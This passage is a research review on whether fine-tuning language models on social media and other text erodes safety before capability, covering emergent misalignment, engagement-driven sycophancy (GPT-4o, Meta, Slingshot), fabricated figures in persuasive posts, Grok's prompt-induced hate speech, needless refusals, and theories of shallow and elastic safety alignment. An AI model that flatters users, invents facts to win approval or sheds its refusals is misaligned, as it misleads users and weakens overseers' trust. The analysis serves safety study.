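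Researchers placed the models in simulated networks and surveyed their opinions at intervals. Simulated users changed their opinions at a rate of 0.057 with the original Qwen2.5 7B and 0.210 with the versions trained on posts. The rate at which they followed the majority rose from 0.275 to 0.505. A classifier that identified the original model's threads almost perfectly was slightly less accurate, at 95.3%, on threads from the trained versions.

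The trained models followed other simulated users more often, but this is weak evidence of sycophancy, which means telling a user what they want to hear. Agreement across the network fell slightly on average (by 0.055), which suggests that opinions had become less stable rather than more conformist. The original model also received a written personality in its prompt and the trained versions did not, so training may not be the only cause of the difference.

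The same Qwen model's answers on TRAIT, a personality test, hardly changed after training on popular tweets, while another kind of social media training made its expressed opinions much more changeable. The experiments used different posts and methods, but they give reason not to treat a stable TRAIT score as proof that nothing about a model's behaviour has changed.

### Crude text and emergent misalignment

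Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can sometimes make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained a model to write insecure code. Models suggested stealing cargo from ships and put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a dinner party, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on the research.

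If harmless but unpleasant text had the same effect, junk tweets might change a model's character without containing any harmful advice. J. Bostock tested a version of this idea in a 2025 LessWrong post, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote 200 correct answers that mentioned excrement, such as manure for improving crops. A separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in them. Bostock trained GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on these answers and then asked it eight open questions 200 times each.

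Harmful answers were rare, but more common than in the original model. They included a wish to hack government systems and advice to mix household cleaning products, which can release toxic gas. A model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions produced fewer harmful answers.

Bostock pointed out a weakness in that comparison. The model's prediction error started at about 6 on the crude answers and 3 on the ordinary ones, and ended near 1 on both. The crude text therefore changed the model more, and the size of the change could matter as much as the subject. A reader rewrote the same examples in the style of mystical philosophy. The starting error was even higher, at about 7, but the model gave fewer harmful answers, so the strangeness of the text alone probably doesn't explain them.

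Evans noted in the comments on the post that fine-tuning on benign data can produce misaligned answers to these questions 1–2% of the time. Another reader doubted that the examples were especially harmful. The experiment took an afternoon and used one small model, so its result is better treated as a reason to run a larger test than as a measurement.

Automatic judges also seem to mistake some odd or incompetent answers for malicious ones. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3 4B appeared misaligned under the standard method after training on several ordinary data sets. When the researchers read the answers, they found that some had drifted into fiction without addressing the question, and others merely gave poor medical advice. Once they discounted those, only "trace amounts" of the effect remained, for the finance and fiction data. A model trained on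 tweets is likely to produce many odd and incompetent answers.

Training on other kinds of data can produce strong effects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) updated all the weights of a 14B Qwen model, as Xing and colleagues did with theirs, and got misaligned answers up to 36% of the time after one pass through the data. Google's Gemma 3 12B took three passes to reach 10%. Models vary widely in susceptibility, as they did with tweets. But AdvBench and HH-RLHF can't detect emergent misalignment, because they measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether it says something harmful in reply to an innocent question. TRAIT comes closer, but it only lets a model choose among prewritten answers.

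### A changed character or a changed way of answering

Xing and colleagues defend TRAIT because it records a model's decisions in concrete situations instead of asking the model to describe itself, and they take those decisions to indicate "internal personalities". But Lee and colleagues, who created the test, treat personality as an observable pattern of behaviour, not as an inner mechanism, and note that they did not test open-ended or extended conversations, among other things. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026), which also uses TRAIT, describes language models as lacking any persistent internal personality.

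On the narrower reading, Llama's answers to these questions changed by far more than the choice of questions could explain. Whether the model would behave differently in conversation is uncertain. A model can evidently become willing to answer harmful requests without also preferring psychopathic choices, so the loss of refusals doesn't confirm a darker character. When half the training data was junk, AdvBench risk matched its level after pure junk, but psychopathy was below the control level.

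The results fit a partial return to the habits of an untuned model better than they fit a new, malicious character. A partial return would explain why control tweets also raised the psychopathy score and why the model's other traits didn't shift to match. It doesn't explain why junk raised the score so much more than control text did. Ruling out chance would require a second training run with a different random seed.

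Researchers can also look for a change of character in a model's internal activations. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, prompted models to write both with and without a trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic", then calculated:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Adding this vector to the model's activations while it writes strengthens the trait. In OLMo-3 7B, usable vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and those early vectors still worked on the finished chat model. A pretrained model can already represent a malicious or flattering character, so training on tweets would not have to create one.

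Findings differ on which later training stage suppresses such traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors weakened mainly during preference training, whereas in Tulu 2 nearly all of the fall in dark TRAIT scores came from instruction tuning. This matters for interpreting the tweet experiment, in which every model had another round of instruction tuning after the tweets but no preference training. If preference training does more to suppress these traits, adding it might have lowered Llama's high score.

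Persona vectors would allow a more direct check than TRAIT. One could train Llama on junk, control tweets or web pages, then measure how far its activations move along the "evil" and "sycophantic" directions while it writes freely. If they moved far only after the junk training, that would be evidence that the model's character had changed. If they hardly moved but the TRAIT scores still differed, the change would more likely be in how the model handles multiple-choice questions.

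## What if the training text is chosen by an audience?

People wrote the tweets in Xing and colleagues' experiment. A developer can also train a model on whichever of its own answers an audience prefers. Some models trained this way invented more facts or flattered their users more. But researchers have rarely measured capability at the same time, so there is little evidence about whether alignment or capability declines first.

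### Training on the winning post

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The title alludes to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about races to the bottom (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*).

In the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote two posts about it. Its instructions were to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. Before each post, the model wrote reasoning that the readers didn't see. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 readers, each with a short biography. The two biographies printed in the paper describe film characters, one of them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each simulated reader commented on the two posts and chose one to like.

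El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the post that most readers chose, together with the reasoning that led to it, and discarded the other post. They call this rejection fine-tuning. In their second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments:

loss = −log p(winning post) − [log p(comment 1) + … + log p(comment 20)]

Here each p is the probability the model gives to that text. A comment can identify which part of a post worked, whereas a vote covers the whole post. But the formula gives each of the 20 comments the same weight as the post, so with this method the model spends much of its training learning to predict text written by GPT-4o-mini.

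El and Zou trained two models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using LoRA. The training set for each task had 1,024 items, in this case news articles, and the models went through it once. At a batch size of 16, the winning posts alone provide only about 64 updates. They then tested the models on 1,024 other articles.

### Invented numbers in social media posts

The "7.5% engagement boost" in the paper's abstract comes from a win rate, not a rise in likes. The original and trained models each wrote a post about the same article, and simulated readers chose between them. Two equally appealing models would each win half the time. After training with text feedback, Qwen won 57.5% of these contests, 7.5 percentage points above even, and Llama won 52.4%.

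GPT-4o then checked the posts for disinformation, which El and Zou defined as any number or quantitative claim not in the article. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the figure as 80. A post that blamed the wrong group for the bombing would pass this test if it contained no new number.

The table gives the percentage of posts that GPT-4o flagged. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education level, income level and whether they lived in an urban or rural home, without a biography.

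| Model | Simulated readers | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Biographies | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Qwen3 8B | Demographics | 2.70 | 2.38 | 4.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biographies | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Demographics | 5.86 | 4.39 | 5.66 |

The abstract's "188.6% more disinformation" refers to Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The abstract's 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behaviour is a rise from about 16 posts to 19. Llama invented fewer numbers after training, even though the simulated readers liked its posts more. It still invented more than Qwen did.

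The "before training" column gives a rough idea of how much these rates vary by chance. Readers can't have influenced a model before training, and its writing instructions don't mention them, yet Qwen's starting rate differs by about 1 point between the two experiments and Llama's by about 2. Most of Llama's declines are no larger than that. Qwen's rise after text feedback is the most consistent result, since its rate reached 4.79% with both audiences, but rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate with only one of them.

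In the sales task with the first audience, misleading claims rose by at most about half a percentage point and appeared in no more than 2.6% of any model's pitches. In the elections task, the share of campaign statements with invented numbers rose from 5–6% to 6.4–7.2%. The share with populist language rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama.

### Simulated readers and missing comparisons

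The simulated readers saw the two posts but not the article, so they had little chance of noticing an invented number. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might know more about the subject and penalize fabrications. They tested the trained Llama on real people only in the sales task, where participants preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its win rate with simulated customers. This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness was real, but the test didn't measure whether real people would have rewarded the false claims.

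Simulated users can also behave differently from real ones in conversation. In *PRISM-X* (2026), human users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. Real audiences also differ from one another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined responses to users who had made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 percentage points. In a dataset with annotators from five countries, the less validating answer led by 2.3 points. Training on an audience's choices could therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on who is choosing.

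The judge adds further uncertainty because the behaviour is so rare. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's disinformation labels on 20 social media posts and agreed with 18. That is reasonable accuracy for a common behaviour, but if GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest post in 60, those errors alone would equal Qwen's starting rate of 1.66%. Each published rate averages three runs of the judge, which reduces noise in the judging but not the variation between training runs.

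A more serious gap is that El and Zou compared each trained model with the original, but not with a copy trained on randomly chosen posts or on the losing ones. Without such a control, we can't tell how much the readers' preferences contributed to Qwen's fabrications and how much came from drift that any further training might cause. Text feedback makes the two even harder to separate, because it adds a large amount of new text as well as the audience's choice.

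El and Zou also looked for misconduct only in the task that each model had trained on. Their subtitle refers to "emergent misalignment", but they did not test whether the misconduct spread to unrelated situations. They report no general capability test such as MMLU or ARC. The models got better at winning contests, but they had practised that task, so the improvement doesn't show whether their reasoning or knowledge changed. The study therefore can't show whether alignment or capability declines faster.

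### User ratings and GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes involving memory and newer data.

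OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Here an alignment trait got worse in a widely used product without an obvious loss of capability. Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding and chat performance generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user feedback.

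But OpenAI published no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether capability fell slightly. It also published no test that isolated the effect of the ratings. The episode is good evidence that a developer can make a model more sycophantic while its usual tests look normal, but weaker evidence that user ratings were the main cause. The ratings may have strengthened an existing tendency. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that in three open models, sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of the scores after it.

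### Engagement training at Meta and Slingshot AI

Meta's developers had similar problems with ratings while training AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and other flattery are common. Users also tended to reward the final answer and leave clarifying questions unrated, so a model that predicted ratings favoured long answers over useful questions. The developers used predicted ratings only to help select training examples, and took their main reward from the preferences of trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were.

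Unlike El and Zou, they measured general capability. Version 7, the last before the public launch, scored lower than the standard Llama 70B model on all eight benchmarks. The gap was 1.7 points on ARC-Challenge and 4.1 on MMLU, but 17.5 on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 19.4 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

The rate at which characters violated their instructions fell from 26.6% of tested cases in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and needless refusals of users' requests fell from over 20% to under 5% by version 15. On these measures, capability suffered while the behaviours Meta was training for got better, which is the opposite of what would happen if alignment eroded first.

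But Nie and colleagues give no rates for flattery, false statements or compliance with harmful requests, the behaviours most likely to suffer. They also mixed safety examples and Llama's own instruction data into the training, which should have protected both alignment and capability. Version 7 came before the large-scale use of live traffic, so its benchmark losses are better evidence about annotators' preferences than about ordinary users' reactions.

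Optimizing too hard for predicted approval eventually failed to increase engagement. The reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, scored version 12 above the old version in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic. In a live test, however, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Meta now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) compared approval with other goals for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. They trained a model to predict 39 user behaviours, such as agreeing with the chatbot, gaining an insight or returning within a few days. A Llama 70B model then wrote several candidate replies at each turn, and the system picked the one with the best predicted results.

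Choosing replies only to win the user's agreement produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that came from using a mix of 26 signals. But simulated users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress when the system optimized for agreement. Zhu and colleagues think these users were disclosing less rather than feeling better, and classify the result as sycophancy. The mix of signals increased appreciation and positive feelings without significantly changing distress. In a live test, a model trained on choices made with the mix also retained more users.

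The Llama model's weights didn't change during the comparison of signals. Selecting among answers it could already write was enough to produce the sycophantic pattern, so approval can change a chatbot's behaviour without any loss of capability. The same signals had different effects when Zhu and colleagues used them to train the model directly with reinforcement learning. Its replies grew from 116 to 253 words with little useful content added, and simulated users disengaged more often even though the reward penalized disengagement.

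### Grok's instructions in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, xAI noticed that Grok was producing offensive replies on X, including antisemitic comments and references to Hitler. xAI blamed an update from the previous night that had accidentally added old instructions to the system around the model. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

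To find the cause, xAI tested individual instructions and identified three, which Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to ignore its core values in order to engage users, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

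If xAI's account is right, Grok's behaviour changed overnight without any new training. The incident is therefore evidence that instructions to be engaging and to match other people's tone can help override trained behaviour while a model's weights, and so its underlying capability, stay the same. It doesn't show that training on engaging text erodes alignment.

The instructions may have triggered the hateful replies, but earlier training on X posts may have already made Grok more likely to write them. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that Grok trained partly on X posts and concludes that its training and source material probably played a role. That article appeared two days before xAI's explanation, but the two are compatible. xAI could test this by giving the same instructions to two versions of Grok, one trained with X posts and one without.

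## Why might refusals be lost before knowledge?

Refusals may be easier to lose than knowledge because safety training changes a model less deeply than pretraining does. It mainly changes how an answer begins, it uses far less text, and its effects may depend on a few sensitive directions in the model's weights. But within a few updates, a model can also lose access to knowledge it still stores, so a test can show an early loss of skill too. None of the main experiments behind these ideas used social media posts.

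### Refusals in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they called shallow safety alignment. In their test, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The base version of the same model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its response with the opening words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The base model had evidently learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed by making such openings likely and changing little else. A comparison of the base and chat models supported this, since their probabilities differed most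 over the first few tokens.

The usual training methods encourage models to refuse mainly at the start of an answer. People who write example answers have no reason to start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. Preference training scores the model's own answers, and once nearly all of its answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, the model gets almost no practice at stopping partway through.

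An example with invented numbers shows how little has to change. Suppose a model can open its answer to a harmful request in only two ways, by refusing or by complying. Then:

P(harmful answer) = P(complying opening) × P(harm after it) + P(refusing opening) × P(harm after it)

Suppose a model opens its replies to harmful requests with a refusal 98% of the time. It goes on to give harmful help 90% of the time after a complying opening and 2% of the time after a refusing one, so its overall rate of harmful help is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 4%. If further training lowers the chance of a refusing opening to 40% and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises to 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.02, or about 55%.

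The extra training has changed only the odds that the model opens with a refusal rather than with compliance, from 49:1 to 2:3. It has not taught the model anything harmful. The model's answer to a question about the boiling point of water never depended on those odds, so its score on a science test stays the same. For the model to lose its scientific knowledge, training would have to change many separate probabilities, at different places in different answers.

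Qi and colleagues tested whether refusals depend on the opening tokens of a response by protecting those tokens during fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on conversation summaries raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When the researchers penalized changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than later changes, the rate reached only 3.2%, and the summaries scored nearly as well (50.1 against 51.7). With training on database queries, the penalty reduced the rate from 15.4% to 3.2%. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter, because the researchers intervened on them directly. But Google's Gemma 7B went through the same ordinary training and its rate never rose above 2.9%, so dependence on the opening tokens alone doesn't explain why Llama lost its refusals and Gemma kept them.

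*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly the model's internal state at that marker separated harmful from harmless text. The model therefore still recognizes harm late in an answer, even if its habit of acting on that recognition is mostly confined to the start. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, but its training method spreads the difference alignment makes across a passage in which the model assesses the request before deciding. Shallow alignment seems to result from how developers train models, so it may vary between models.

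The account is also harder to apply to tweets. Every example in ordinary fine-tuning contains an answer and so trains the model on how answers begin, but a tweet contains no answer. The Alpaca round that followed the tweets did contain answers, all of them helpful, which may be why that round alone seems to have removed so many of Llama's refusals.

### The pull of the larger dataset

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute the fragility of refusals to the amount of text used to train them. They treat a language model as a compression program. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a suitable code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Training lowers this same quantity, apart from the base of the logarithm, so training a model amounts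 to finding a short code for its training text.

A model of limited size has to use one code for everything. In Ji and colleagues' idealized version, the probability it gives to any continuation is an average over its datasets, weighted by their size:

p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

Here D₁ is the pretraining text, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ the new text, and |D| is the size of each. Adding new text makes the code fit both older datasets worse. Ji and colleagues derive that the fit to each worsens in inverse proportion to its size, and they compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one:

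F ∝ |Dᵢ| × (change in the distance between the model and Dᵢ)

If the pretraining text were 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the same disturbance would move the model about 10,000 times further from the alignment data than from the pretraining text. The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The tendency to return to the pretrained behaviour is called elasticity.

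The main experiment in *Language Models Resist Alignment* trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on smaller numbers of unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster, and then the decline levelled off. This is consistent with a model returning quickly towards its behaviour before safety training and then settling. However, the unsafe data was deliberately the opposite of the safe data, so the experiment doesn't show that neutral text causes the same return.

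Bach and colleagues came closer to testing that by tuning models on harmless instruction data and measuring how far they ended up from the original pretrained and aligned versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on the examples with the largest gradients left the model closer to the pretrained version than training on examples with moderate gradients did (a divergence of 0.51 against 0.68) and further from the aligned one (0.14 against 0.06). In parts of the final layer, larger gradients were also slightly more likely to point from the aligned weights back towards the pretrained ones, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41, but there was no relation in the middle layers. So the models drifted in the predicted direction, but the short answers in the large-gradient examples could have caused this without any elastic force.

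The theory has gaps. The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but a developer adds new text last, without any of the earlier data to pull the model back. It also assumes the data follow a specific statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. They also found that larger Qwen models reverted faster, but in the tweet experiment the smaller of the two Qwen2.5 models lost more safety.

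A deeper problem with the theory is that some capabilities also come partly from small datasets, such as the habit of working through a problem on request. If behaviours learned from smaller datasets are easier to lose, that habit should be as fragile as refusal.

### Sensitive directions and a curved path

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines why training on harmless tasks often weakens a model's safety. A model's weights can be pictured as a single point in a space with billions of dimensions, and training moves that point. Earlier research suggested that safety depends on movement in only a few of those dimensions. If training on an unrelated task moved the point in a random direction, about d/n of the movement (measured by squared length) would fall in d sensitive directions out of n. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 8 billion weights,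 that is one part in 8 million, so harmless training should leave safety almost untouched.

Their answer is that training follows a curved path. They prove that alignment must degrade if three things hold together, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- Safe behaviour depends on a small set of directions, and a small movement along any of them changes the model's answers sharply.
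- The new training at first points almost entirely away from those directions.
- The direction of training turns as the weights move, and it turns towards the sensitive directions.

The predicted rate of decline comes from the third part. After training for a time t, the change in the weights is approximately:

change ≈ −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg

where g is the starting gradient and Hg describes how the gradient turns along the path. The first term hardly touches the sensitive directions, so movement along them comes from the second term and grows with t². The loss of alignment grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16, which would look like a long safe period followed by a sudden failure. If the training pointed partly towards the sensitive directions from the outset, the loss would grow with t² instead.

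The fourth-power law is a lower bound for an initial period of unspecified length. The proof also assumes that the starting model is perfectly aligned, although Springer and colleagues say weaker conditions would do. More importantly for the order of loss, the same argument applies to any skill that depends on a few sharp directions. Safety falls first only if its directions are sharper than those behind knowledge, or if the training path bends towards them more. Springer and colleagues found the expected concentration when they analysed 100 safe answers, but that doesn't show answers to science questions depend on a broader set of directions.

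Springer and colleagues also trained Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for how far each model's weights had moved along the sensitive directions. When they updated all the weights, bad medical or financial advice produced scores similar to those for openly harmful data, and most ordinary datasets scored much lower. With LoRA, the score didn't reliably predict harm. They did not measure how the gradient turns, because that takes too much computing, so the part of the condition that distinguishes their theory remains untested. Llama's harmfulness score was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on conversation summaries or school mathematics, although they write that every kind of fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

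Some evidence contradicts the premise that safety has its own directions in a model's weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that helpful and harmful training changed the weights along strongly overlapping directions. According to the paper, these directions form a general "learning subspace," and filtering them out suppresses ordinary learning too. If so, refusals and skills should weaken at more similar speeds. The overlap can't be complete, though, because Guo and colleagues kept most of a model's safety by blocking changes along selected directions, with little loss of specialist skill.

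### Refusal inside the model

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) looked at activations instead of weights. They identified a few activation directions associated with refusing in the original aligned model, then followed Llama 3.1 8B through standard fine-tuning. In the table, alignment is the cosine between the model's activation on a harmful request and the part of that activation that lies along the refusal directions, so 1 means a complete match. Drift measures how far the refusal directions have rotated, from 0 (no change) to 1.

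| Training steps | Alignment | Drift | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 41% |

Harmful requests activated the refusal directions less and less, with activation strength falling by 32%, and the directions themselves moved. The damage was greatest around the middle of the network.

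These figures show no sign of a fourth-power law. The rate of harmful answers rose by 4 points in the first 100 steps, so the law would predict a rise of 64 points by step 200, but the actual rise was 10. The comparison is loose, since the law concerns a different measure of loss and may apply only to a shorter period. The drift figures are also oddly regular, rising by exactly 0.06 between checkpoints after step 100, whether the checkpoints are 100, 200 or 300 steps apart. The table gives no spread across repeated runs, so the exact shape of the decline deserves little weight.

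Asif and Amiri then penalized changes along the refusal directions during training. Llama answered 35% of AdvBench's harmful requests after ordinary LoRA training on medical questions, but only 4% after training with the penalty. The penalty lowered accuracy on the medical questions from 79.2% to 77.5%. Training on school mathematics and general instructions gave similar results. Refusal therefore seems separable enough from new learning that a developer can protect it and lose only about 2 points of accuracy on the new task.

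They conclude that the loss of safety isn't just general forgetting, but their measurements don't establish this. They didn't track the directions behind arithmetic or factual recall in the same way, and those might have drifted just as far. Their main analysis of the models' internals also used deliberately harmful training examples, and for harmless data they report only how the models behaved.

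### Knowledge that only seems lost

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, showed that a model can fail a test of knowledge it still has. They summarize the idea as:

task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

"Task alignment" here means the ability to apply knowledge to a particular kind of task, and has nothing to do with safety.

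To separate the two parts, they invented people, each with a birthday, university, employer and other details. They trained a model from scratch on 100,000 of these people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Because the halves didn't overlap, a model that had forgotten the answers could not have relearned them this way. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model saved at step 150 and to 96% for the one saved at the end of training. The first 150 steps had disrupted how the model answered but left almost all of its knowledge intact.

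Llama 3 8B showed a similar pattern on a series of eight practical tasks, including code completion and mathematics. Its accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded during later training. Zheng and colleagues regard the loss of refusals as the same kind of event. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) explicitly links the two by arguing that ordinary task-following, like refusal, is only a few tokens deep.

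Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how such a collapse can happen. Questions about different people resemble one another, so their internal representations share a common component. If the answers to the new questions all come from one part of the vocabulary, every update pushes towards that part, and the shared component carries the push to the old questions as well:

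rate of change of an old representation ≈ −α × average error on the new facts

where α is the strength of the shared component. The old representations all move together and keep their positions relative to one another, but the new answers now outcompete the old ones. In their experiments, recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then declined slowly for good. Subtracting the common shift removed the collapse. When the new answers were spread as widely as the old ones, recall declined slowly from the start.

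How fast a capability appears to fall therefore depends partly on how uniform the new text is. Training on narrow text can quickly stop a model from recalling facts it still stores, while the lasting loss of individual facts takes much longer. These experiments tested factual recall, mostly in small models trained on synthetic data, so reasoning and retrieval from long texts may behave differently.

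### Predictions for training on tweets

The elasticity account most strongly predicts that safety will decline first, because there is far more pretraining text than alignment data. The shallow alignment account predicts the same order if capability means stored knowledge, and the geometric argument does so only if safety is unusually sensitive. The spurious forgetting account predicts that safety and capability will decline at similar speeds on any test that depends on a trained way of responding, and that stored knowledge will decline later.

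Of the main experiments, the closest to social media was one in which Ji and colleagues used film reviews from IMDb, but in that experiment they measured whether the model wrote positively, not whether it refused. Xing and colleagues describe alignment as "not deeply internalized" and attribute the lasting damage in their models to "persistent representational drift rather than format mismatch". They infer this from scores that stayed low after retraining, which are indirect evidence for any particular mechanism.

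Xing and colleagues' results count against the spring formula, which accounts for the amount of new text but has no term for the length or style of each post. It can't explain why short tweets weakened Llama's refusals much more than the same amount of long ones. The geometric theory allows different datasets to have different effects. Xing and colleagues updated all the weights, the setting in which the overlap score worked best, and a higher score after short tweets than after long ones would support the theory.

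Shallow alignment does not easily explain the order of loss in Llama. Thought-skipping also depends largely on how an answer begins, since a model that opens with the answer has already skipped the reasoning. If shallow habits are lost first, refusal and reasoning should have weakened together. But when half the training text was junk, AdvBench risk was already as high as with pure junk, while step-by-step reasoning had declined only a fifth as much as it did with pure junk.

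The Alpaca round may account for part of that gap. It restored much of Llama's lost RULER score, as spurious forgetting would predict. Its examples trained the model to follow instructions and answer questions, but almost none contained refusals. Xing and colleagues measured safety only after that round, so Llama could have lost its skills and its refusals at the same rate at first and still have ended with very different scores for the two.

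## Can retraining undo the changes?

Further training undid part of the damage to Llama 3 8B and probably restored more of the lost safety than of the lost reasoning. But Xing and colleagues tried only general-purpose repairs, none of which taught the model to refuse. Other researchers have reversed a different kind of misbehaviour with about 120 well-chosen examples, although traces of it can return when a prompt resembles the data that caused it.

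### Critiques instead of retraining

Xing and colleagues first tried to improve the junk-trained Llama's answers without changing its weights. Most of its failures on ARC-Challenge involved thought-skipping, so the model might still have been able to reason if prompted to. The researchers showed Llama its draft answer with a list of faults, such as missing reasoning, an unfinished step or a factual error, and told it to write a better one. Llama wrote the list itself in one version of the test, and GPT-4o-mini did in the other.

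With its own critiques, Llama skipped fewer steps but got more questions wrong than with no critique. It added reasoning but didn't find its factual and logical mistakes. GPT-4o-mini's critiques worked much better. After six rounds, Llama skipped steps about as rarely as the model that had seen no tweets, and more of its answers were correct.

Xing and colleagues take the failure of self-critique as a sign that the decline goes deeper than a bad habit. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't include the original Llama critiquing its own answers, and small models may be poor at this whatever text they were trained on. The outside critic's success is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini was given the question as well as the answer and could name a specific error, so some of the improvement may come from its knowledge of science rather than from Llama recovering its skill. The researchers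 used critiques only on ARC-Challenge, so the test doesn't measure refusals.

### More instructions and cleaner text

They then trained the damaged model further in three ways. The first was more instruction tuning, from the usual 5,000 Alpaca examples up to 50,000. The second was continual pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 web pages, and the third was training on up to 1.2 million tokens of the long, unpopular control tweets. They followed both the second and the third with a round of instruction tuning on Alpaca.

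Scores improved more clearly with additional instruction tuning than with either kind of raw text, but the amounts of data were not equal. The 50,000 instruction examples contained about 5.9 million tokens, 4.8 times as many as the junk set, while the web text was only about twice the size of the junk set. Instruction tuning also gives a model practice in answering requests, which every test requires.

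Training on C4, a dataset of web pages, had already weakened refusals in an undamaged Llama, so it was unlikely to restore them in a damaged one.

### How much came back

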